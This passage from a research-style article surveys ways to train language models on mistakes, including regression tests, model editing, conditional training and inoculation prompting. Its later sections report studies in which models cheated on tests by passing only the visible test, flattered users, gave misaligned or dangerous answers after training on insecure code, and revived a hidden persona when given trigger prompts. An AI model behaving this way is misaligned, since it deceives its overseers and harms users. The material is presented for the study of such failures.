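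The three-valued reward made the models more reliable, but perhaps mainly by changing how confident they had to be before answering. Wei and colleagues found that, even before this training, taking a majority vote over many of the Llama model's answers made it more accurate and made it abstain more. The model therefore already had some information about which of its answers were likely to be right. A penalty can improve reliability by making a model use that information. If the model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the same penalty will remove right answers along with wrong ones.

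Fixed rewards have other weaknesses. *KARL* (2026) found that three-valued rewards can lead to "abstention collapse", in which a model abstains in every attempt at a question. Under GRPO, the model then learns nothing from those attempts, just as when every attempt is wrong. *TIAR* (2026) argues against giving the same reward for abstaining on easy and hard questions, and proposes one that ranges from +1 when every attempt at a question fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. This strengthens the push to abstain on hard questions and to answer easy ones, but abstaining and answering still have the same expected reward at a success rate of 50%, the same threshold as before.

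That threshold is far too low for some uses, such as medical advice, and a developer can choose a better one by estimating how much harm a wrong answer does. Based on the averages in the table, Llama trained with three rewards is a better choice than Llama trained with two if a wrong answer does more than about 13% as much harm as a right answer does good. R-Tuning improves on the untrained Llama only if that figure is above 62%, and even then Llama trained with three rewards does better.

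## Do fixes for separate mistakes add up?

Fixes for separate mistakes often don't add up when developers apply them one after another, because a later fix can undo an earlier one or break something that used to work. Training on all the failures together, mixed with some of the original data, usually works much better. Even then, two fixes can conflict so badly that no single model can have the full effect of both.

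Developers commonly repair a model in rounds. They collect its failures, train it against them, release the result and start collecting again. Each round changes weights that the model's other answers also depend on, so one fix can undo another. Researchers study this problem under names such as negative flips, forgetting and interference.

### Counting what breaks

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model got right and the updated version gets wrong. Suppose the old version answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly. The update corrects 50 of the 100 wrong answers but gets 30 of the 900 right ones wrong, so the new version answers 920 correctly. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but 3% of all cases are negative flips, and 30 of the new version's 80 errors are new. Some researchers instead divide the number of flips by the 900 cases the old version got right, which gives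 3.3%.

Updates to real models can introduce new mistakes. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that as many as three in ten errors after an update were ones the old model had not made.

Negative flips also occur without a patch. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were losses, replacing one classifier with the other would break 5.2% of cases without improving overall accuracy. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found that changing only the random seed of BERT, an early Google language model, broke 2.3% to 4.2% of cases on four language tasks. A fair test of a patch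 therefore compares its flips with those from retraining the model without the patch.

Yan and colleagues reduced flips by training the new model to copy the old one, mainly where the old one was right. They added this term to the ordinary loss for each example:

(α + βc) · D(new, old),

where c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong, D measures the distance between the two models' outputs, and α and β set the strength of the copying. This cut flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and barely changed the error rate. Averaging the outputs of many networks, in both the old and new versions, cut flips to 1.70% but took about 16 times as many weights.

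Copying works less well when the two versions are very different. *MUSCLE* (2024) used a related method to cut flips by 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but by only 1% to 5% in updates with a large gap in performance.

### Regressions between current models

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they shuffled the version labels to check for false alarms, they found almost no reliable changes.

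| Update | Test | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
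| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update made the answers to some questions reliably better and the answers to others reliably worse. Such changes were probably more common in the study than most users would see, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' answers still varied. The study also can't show that particular fixes interfered with each other, since Xu and Wu compared finished models without access to what OpenAI changed in training.

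Some of the losses concern format. The 3.9-point drop in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points under a looser scoring rule that allows for differences in surface formatting. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual check of Anthropic's Claude models, found that some versions added explanations when asked for only code. Losses can also depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 made 4.8% of judgements about search results worse with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

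### When one fix excludes another

The clearest proof that two fixes can conflict comes from image recognition. Small, deliberate changes to an image can fool a classifier. The usual fix is adversarial training, which generates such changes and trains the model on the altered images with their correct labels. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* whether one model could resist several kinds of change at once.

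In their construction, each example belongs to class +1 or class −1. It has one strong feature, which usually equals the class, and many weak features, random numbers that lean slightly towards the class. Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time and there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 for class +1 or −0.02 for class −1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time.

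An attacker can either shift every feature by up to 0.04 or make changes that total no more than 2.

| Classifier relies on | No attack | Every feature shifted by 0.04 | Changes totalling 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Shifting every feature reverses the sign of the sum of the weak features but barely changes the strong one. Using the whole budget of 2 on the strong feature flips it from +1 to −1, with little effect on the sum of the weak ones.

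Combining the features doesn't help. Suppose the strong feature is +1 and the weak features lean towards −1. The example could be from class +1 with its weak features reversed by the attacker, or from class −1 with its strong feature reversed. The two cases are statistically identical, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, the same as always answering +1.

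They note that real data are far more complicated, so the proof doesn't make such conflicts inevitable in practice. Their experiments found a smaller loss of robustness. On CIFAR10, a model trained against small changes to every pixel resisted that attack 71.0% of the time, and another trained against more concentrated changes resisted those 66.2% of the time. Without a conflict, one model could have achieved 66.2% against an attacker free to choose either kind of change. A model trained against both achieved 61.1%, which was still better than the specialised models' 16.4% and 53.1%.

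On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a model trained against both pixel noise and small rotations reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with a possible 91.4%. Accuracy fell to 62.6% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. Training against each kind of mistake didn't fully protect the model against their combination.

### A fix that teaches a shortcut

Fixes to language models often conflict for a less fundamental reason, which is that the model can fit the new examples with too simple a rule. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes a classifier that rated neutral statements about immigration as negative. After training on such statements labeled neutral, it often rated strong opinions about immigration as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". It had apparently learned to associate the topic with the neutral label. Similarly,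 safety-trained models can learn to refuse any request containing "kill", and image models trained on hard negatives can learn to reject any reworded caption.

Their tool, AdaTest, looks for these shortcuts by repeating the search after every fix. A language model proposes tests similar to those the classifier has failed, and a person keeps the valid ones. The developer then trains the classifier on equal parts original training data and correctly labeled failures.

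Ribeiro and Lundberg tested this on a model that detects duplicate questions. "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?" should count as duplicates. After one round of training on such pairs, the model also treated questions about becoming more of one thing and more of its opposite as duplicates. The error was found and corrected in the next round. The table compares the full loop, which took about three rounds per topic, with a single round of examples written from templates.

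| Training | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy on PAWS, a harder outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fixes | 91.9% | 44.4% |
| Examples from templates | 91.0% | 32.9% |
| AdaTest | 91.1% | 53.8% |

Both kinds of fix slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, but only AdaTest's repeated loop improved results on the outside test. AdaTest's examples were also more varied, which could explain some of the difference. But models trained only on its first round still tended to get worse on other topics, so the repetition itself seems to matter.

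Counterfactually edited data are another way to prevent shortcuts. An editor changes a text just enough to change its label, for example by turning "a gripping film" into "a tedious film". The pair isolates the word that matters, but the model learns little from it about features the edit left alone, such as sarcasm. Ribeiro and Lundberg tried thousands of labelled edits from the tool Polyjuice on the duplicate-question model. The edits fixed two topics, broke one and lowered the PAWS score to 37.8%. About 250 AdaTest examples fixed 11 topics and broke none. A topic counted as broken only if its error rate rose above 20%, so smaller increases could have gone unnoticed.

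They hypothesize that edits work best when aimed at cases the existing data leave undecided, which would explain why a smaller set chosen from the model's own failures did better.

### Edits that overwrite one another

Model editing changes selected weights directly, usually to update a fact such as who is president. A common approach treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. The key is a list of numbers representing the subject. Multiplying it by the layer's weights, W, produces a value that leads to the answer. An edit changes W so that the key produces a new value, while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

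Suppose W has two weights, both zero, and the first edit requires the key (1, 0) to produce 1. W becomes (1, 0). The second edit requires the key (0.8, 0.6) to produce 0, but it now produces 0.8. The smallest correction changes W to (0.36, −0.48), which satisfies the second edit but lowers the first key's output from 1 to 0.36. W = (1, −1.33) would satisfy both edits, so the damage comes from making the second edit without accounting for the first. The damage also depends on overlap between the keys. An edit to the key (0, 1), which doesn't overlap with (1, 0), would have left the first key's output at 1.

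Thousands of such edits can ruin a model. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. Two established methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, failed after 2,000 sequential edits, with sharp falls in editing success and general language ability. When they solved for all the edits together, the model still worked after 10,000.

The joint solution minimises

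λ₁‖WK − V‖² + λ₂‖WK₀ − V₀‖²,

where K and V hold the keys and desired values of every edit so far, K₀ and V₀ hold those of the knowledge to preserve, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. Liu and colleagues derive a rule that makes one edit at a time but arrives at the same weights as solving for all of them together. It keeps a running summary of the keys, so it doesn't have to store every past edit. The equivalence is exact in theory, although rounding errors can build up in practice.

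Edits made with ordinary fine-tuning or with preference pairs (DPO) can fail sooner. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy on two Qwen3-VL models fell close to zero by the 250th sequential edit with either method. On the smaller model, recent edits survived much better than early ones, which suggests that the model was forgetting the earlier edits.

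Better methods for sequential editing can postpone the decline. *BetaEdit* (2026) found that several editors remained effective through 10,000 edits when they used a particular method to account for past edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that with earlier editors, models' scores on general language tasks fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits, while its own method avoided collapse through all 20,877.

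### Replaying old cases and merging fixes

Replay, or rehearsal, means mixing old cases into the training for a new fix. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested replay on small language models with frozen weights. Each "skill" was a short block of learned numbers placed before the input. One skill moved the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped the digits in each neighbouring pair, turning 66473782 into 66747328. Skills that worked well alone almost always failed when the model had to apply two of them in one step.

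The researchers repaired these combinations by retraining one of the two skills. With eight examples of the combined task, the retrained skill's typical accuracy on its original task fell to between 0.9% and 23.0%, depending on the model and run. When they also included rehearsal, training the skill on its original task with the same inputs, that accuracy stayed between 88.9% and 99.0%. Rehearsal doubled the number of training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much it would help if the total number were fixed.

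With many more examples, training fixed the combined task for most pairs of skills without much loss on the original tasks. On each of three small models, 26 of 27 pairs reached 95% accuracy on the combined task with 1,024 examples. With the largest training sets, no skill lost more than five points on its original task.

Merging combines fixes that developers have worked out separately. In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with written instructions for AI agents that edit spreadsheets, leaving the models' weights unchanged. One set of agents examined failed attempts and proposed changes to the instructions. The researchers then either merged all the proposals at once, removing duplicates and settling conflicts, or applied them one after another.

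| Method | Larger model, tasks passed | Smaller model, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge all proposals at once | 65.8% | 27.0% |
| Update after every attempt | 61.8% | 26.0% |
| Update after every four attempts | 59.0% | 26.2% |

Merging clearly did better on the larger model. On the smaller one the differences were slight, and updating after every attempt did better on two other measures. Ni and colleagues also tried adding whichever proposal helped most at each step. Progress soon stalled, partly because new proposals caused failures on tasks that already worked and partly because many repeated earlier advice.

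Merging the weights of separate models has less support. Harmon (2025) found in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting.

### Predicting which fixes will combine

Shared features are one sign that two fixes may conflict. Two edits with overlapping keys can disturb each other, and two fixes that need opposite responses to the same features may have no joint solution. Training the fixes together is a direct test, because it finds a compromise if the model can learn one and otherwise shows the errors that remain.

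Success with one combination of skills does not reliably predict success with another. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, repaired skills on one small model were 90.4% accurate with the partners used in training but 10.4% accurate with a new partner, compared with 5.7% without repair. Even replacing a partner with a separately trained version that did the same job lowered typical accuracy from 98.0% to 12.7% on one model and from 95.3% to 0.5% on another.

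Predicting individual flips is also difficult. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested signals such as the new model's confidence and its disagreement with the old one. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while disagreement more often helped with programming and harder mathematics. They then sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This clearly improved only one of the three updates they highlight, by 1.8 points, or about three programming problems. In the other two, using the old model did not clearly correct more answers than it made wrong.

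Developers therefore still need regression tests, which rerun old cases after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of important tasks and past failures. Such a set can catch an old mistake that returns, but developers need fresh tests like AdaTest's to find a new shortcut.

Each case also needs several runs. If both versions answer a question correctly 90% of the time, comparing one answer from each will show a negative flip 9% of the time, even though accuracy hasn't changed. Xu and Wu cite a study of smaller open models in which comparing single answers missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't.

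## Can a model learn from mistakes without being penalised for them?

A model can learn from mistakes without penalties if developers label the mistakes, repair them, or train the model to make them only on request. These methods use the ordinary loss, so they avoid the unbounded penalties that can ruin a training run. But the model often keeps the ability to make the mistake, and an unexpected prompt can trigger it. Many of these mistakes aren't negative examples in the sense used so far, because training makes the model more likely to produce them in at least one context.

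### Labelling text as good or bad

In conditional training, developers score each sentence or line of the training text. They put a marker meaning "good" before those that score at or above a threshold and one meaning "bad" before the rest. The model trains on all of the text with the usual cross-entropy loss. When the model is used, developers start its output with the "good" marker.

Suppose the training text contains the sum 17 + 25 a hundred times, 80 times with the answer 42 marked good and 20 times with the answer 32 marked bad. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies. Without markers, the trained model would give 32 a probability of 20%. With markers, it should give 32 a probability of almost zero after the good marker and nearly 100% after the bad one.

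Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested conditional training during pretraining, when a model first learns from raw text. They compared it with filtering out low-scoring text, the unlikelihood loss, and two methods that weight text by its reward. The tasks were to avoid toxic language, avoid private information and follow Python's style guide. Conditional training gave the best trade-off, in that no other method matched people's preferences better without losing more capability. They also found that using feedback from the start worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by tuning on feedback, which they describe as learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. These 2023 results concern pretraining, so they don't settle how the methods would compare in tuning a current chatbot.

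The markers complicate both using the model and measuring its capability. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes blocking both markers while the model writes, so that it can't switch itself to "bad" halfway through. The thesis also reports a loss of capability, and suggests that missing markers contributed to it, because the test text, written by GPT-3, had none and was therefore unfamiliar to the model.

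Renxi Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea in 2024 to agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. According to *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, they added a prefix to each whole attempt to mark failures. Like a single reward for a whole solution, the prefix doesn't separate good steps from bad ones. But the model still trains on the good steps in a failed attempt, whereas a penalty would make it less likely to repeat them.

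### Repairing mistakes, or showing them in the prompt

Developers can also turn a wrong solution into a right one. Suppose a model adds 27 and 15, forgets to carry the 1 and answers 32. A person or a stronger model marks the missed carry and rewrites the solution from there, ending at 42. Developers can then use the corrected solution as an ordinary good example of a step the model is known to get wrong. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common strategy, usually with a stronger "teacher" model doing the rewriting.

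Keeping a faulty step in the training text could teach the model to notice and correct its own mistakes, but training with the ordinary loss would also teach it to make them. Developers can avoid teaching the mistakes by leaving the faulty tokens out of the loss while still letting the model read them.

Contrastive prompts need no training. They show the model a good answer and a bad one, and the model must infer the difference. This works well for matters of taste, such as a company's preferred tone, where a user can supply two examples more easily than a rule. The method depends on how well the model already follows instructions, so it helps weak models least. The effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

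### Imitating wrong solutions

Tian and colleagues trained models to copy wrong solutions without marking the solutions as wrong, correcting them or penalising the models for them. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from a mathematics dataset and from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and sorted the solutions by whether the final answer matched the key. They then trained five models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, on the right solutions, on an equal number of wrong ones, or on both sets together.

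The table gives the results of training on the mathematics solutions, averaged here over the five models.

| Training | Mathematics | General knowledge and reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 40.1 | 36.3 |
| Right solutions | 50.4 | 53.4 | 53.2 |
| Wrong solutions | 49.8 | 65.3 | 57.3 |
| Both | 50.1 | 65.2 | 57.0 |

Training on wrong solutions worked almost as well as training on right ones for mathematics, and 12 points better on the general tests. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of wrong solutions. They argue that right solutions resemble one another, so a model fits them quickly and picks up shortcuts that work only in mathematics, while wrong solutions contain many kinds of error alongside sound reasoning. In one, the model misread the scale of a graph, doubled the distance a car had travelled and gave its speed as 64 miles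 per hour instead of 32, but the rest of the working was fine. Tian and colleagues also found that the loss fell more slowly on wrong solutions, and that the resulting models spread their probability over more options while reasoning.

The paper's own breakdown of the errors raises a serious doubt about this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sorted the errors in the 3,660 mathematics solutions marked wrong and attributed 2,599 of them (71%) to faulty grading. If Gemini was right, most of the solutions were correct, and were marked wrong because the answer key was wrong or the grading program had failed to read a correct answer.

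The MMLU solutions are a better test, because Gemini attributed only 23% of those marked wrong to grading errors. Models trained on these wrong solutions scored 2.0 points higher on mathematics than models trained on right ones, and 1.4 higher on planning and medicine, but 2.4 lower on general knowledge and reasoning. The large gain therefore came from the dataset with the fewest real mistakes.

Difficulty could explain some of the gain, since models tend to fail on harder problems and Tian and colleagues matched the two sets only by size. The format of the answers could explain more of it. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66% on MMLU but 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, which is far below chance. Some of these scores must therefore depend on whether the grading program can extract the model's answer. Solutions from which a grader had failed to extract an answer may have exposed the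 models to more ways of stating answers.

Other studies from 2026 give the explanation mixed support:

- Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that low-quality solutions broadly hurt results on unfamiliar subjects, while long, verified ones consistently helped.
- *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) agrees that fitting the training data more closely can go with worse results elsewhere. But there the worse solutions were the exploratory ones, full of branches, and removing the most heavily branching ones raised scores by an average of 3.6% on five benchmarks. That is awkward for the idea that exploration is what makes wrong solutions useful.
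- *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* applied Tian and colleagues' recipe to three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The average score fell on all three, by less than two points each time. On the two science tests, which lay outside the training subject, three of the six scores rose and two fell.

Tian and colleagues also propose a way to train on everything without sorting it. Their method, GLOW, weights each example by

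w = α(1 − σ(βΔ)),

where Δ is how far its loss fell since the previous pass through the data, σ is the function used in the DPO loss, and α and β are constants. With β at 12, an example whose loss hasn't moved gets six times the weight of one whose loss fell by 0.2. This improved the general scores of models trained on the mathematics mixture by about a point.

After further reinforcement learning, one GLOW model scored 76.5% on MMLU, compared with 72.8% for a model that began with ordinary training. Both had trained on the mixture, so the result supports the weighting but doesn't show whether wrong solutions prepare a model better than right ones. That needs a separate test, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* that an advantage from supervised training can shrink or reverse after identical reinforcement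 learning.

### When bad examples spread

Copying flawed arithmetic may be harmless, but copying harmful behaviour can change how a model behaves on other tasks too. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained chatbots to answer programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user it was insecure. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of test questions after this training, and to 65% when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

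In a control experiment, the model trained on the same insecure code, but the user in each example had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. That model showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions. Since the code was the same, the difference came from the request. A helpful assistant could write insecure code when asked, but wouldn't give it to a user who didn't know it was insecure.

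Harmless examples can also cause misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found some after training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tian and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results can't rule out such side effects. Ren and colleagues measured safety and found that it got worse as reasoning improved.

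### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting builds on that control experiment. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, train as usual on the unchanged responses, and remove the instruction when the model is deployed.

Tan and colleagues' simplest test used mathematics answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits when trained on these answers. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model replied in English after training, still often in capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it replied in lower-case Spanish.

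They attribute this to the instruction making the behaviour less surprising. Cross-entropy pushes up the logit of the correct option in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that option. If we treat the choice of language as a single option and the model would normally pick Spanish 1% of the time, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises that to 95%, the push is only 0.05, which leaves little to learn about Spanish. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model still learns to use them.

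Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tests and unpopular tastes. A placebo instruction with similar wording but no mention of the fault didn't work. The effective instruction described malice in general and didn't mention insecure code, which the inoculated models still wrote without being asked.

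In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did reduce the specific fault. They trained a small Qwen model entirely on programs that cheat by passing only the test shown in the prompt, with instructions that asked for such programs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model later wrote more correct programs than it had before training. It had apparently learned how to format and write code from the cheating examples without learning to cheat. The method also worked against flattery, toxic replies on Reddit and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

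Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction by testing how strongly each candidate brings out the bad behaviour before training. In four of five cases, this correlated with how well the instruction worked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the small Qwen model cheat before training, yet some still protected it. This fits poorly with the idea that inoculation works by reducing surprise from the start, although the model may have learned to follow the instruction early in training.

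The wording can matter a great deal. For flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Using the method on clean data, where the fault never appeared, did not significantly harm performance on the main task, but in one of two checks it made the model worse at following instructions.

### What brings the behaviour back

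Later tests found that inoculation hides much of the behaviour instead of preventing the model from learning it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model against five kinds of bad advice. With no system prompt, 1.2% of its answers were misaligned. When they restored the line about being malicious and evil, 48.1% were.

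The second figure isn't very worrying on its own, because the prompt is an explicit request for malice. Results from harmless prompts are better evidence. Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculated GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers when told to be truth-seeking, or to be direct and honest. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

The most extreme experiment mixed 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with 3,000 ordinary training examples. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of replies when a question used the same unusual formatting as the 90 answers. Inoculating it during training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing nearly removed this behaviour in most training runs. But restoring the instruction after training raised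 the figure to almost 100%, and the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back in a substantial share of replies. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only under very similar wording, so the results of one experiment don't reliably predict those of another.

Some training conditions reduce the problem. In another test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, then restored the inoculation prompt and asked unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% when it had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning behind each false answer cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. The reasoning often includes a statement that the user wants a wrong answer, which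 probably acts as a further inoculation.

Diluting the bad examples has a similar weakness. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation seemed fine on the standard questions, but it was misaligned 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answers as Python code. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code, instead of alongside it, reduced the rate with that prompt to 0.41%. The order of training may therefore matter a lot, although the two experiments also used different amounts of data.

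Developers can search for such triggers if they know what the bad examples looked like, but will struggle to guess them otherwise. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's hidden embedding just before it answers a prompt with its average embedding over the inoculated training examples. For the seven-billion-weight model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how strongly a prompt revived the bad advice, compared with 0.67 for similarity of wording. For capital letters, similarity of wording was no help, with a correlation of −0.24, while the internal measure reached 0.90. The study covers two behaviours in one family of models, and a correlation can't prove that the similarity causes the relapse, but the internal measure offers an easy way to choose which prompts to test.

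### How the alternatives compare with penalties

| Method | What it needs | Without the label, instruction or examples |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Outputs marked as wrong | No change, since the penalty doesn't depend on them |
| Labelling | A score for every piece of text, and enough good text for contrast | The model is on unfamiliar ground and may write either kind |
| Correcting | A person or stronger model to find and repair the faulty step | No change, since the model trained on right answers |
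| Contrastive prompts | A good and a bad example in each prompt | The effect disappears |
| Imitating wrong solutions | No sorting, if right and wrong solutions are mixed | No change, but nothing separates the mistakes from the rest |
| Inoculation | A description of the fault, but no marks on individual examples | The fault is mostly suppressed, until a similar prompt revives it |

Every method that trains on these examples minimises cross-entropy, which can't fall below zero. An example's effect on training shrinks as the model fits it, which doesn't happen with a fixed penalty on log p. This makes training steadier, but the results can still vary. Dubiński and colleagues did ten runs with the same Hitler data and the same instruction, and one failed to suppress the persona at all.

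Inoculation suits a developer who wants most of what a dataset teaches and can name the part to leave out. For example, a developer may want a model to learn coding from programs that are well written but cheat on their tests. Labelling suits cases where developers can score the text automatically and control the start of every output in the product. Both are poor choices for a customer's address or instructions for making a weapon, because they train the model to produce that text when the context calls for it. Removing such material before training is safer. If the model has already learned it, developers need the penalties used in unlearning.
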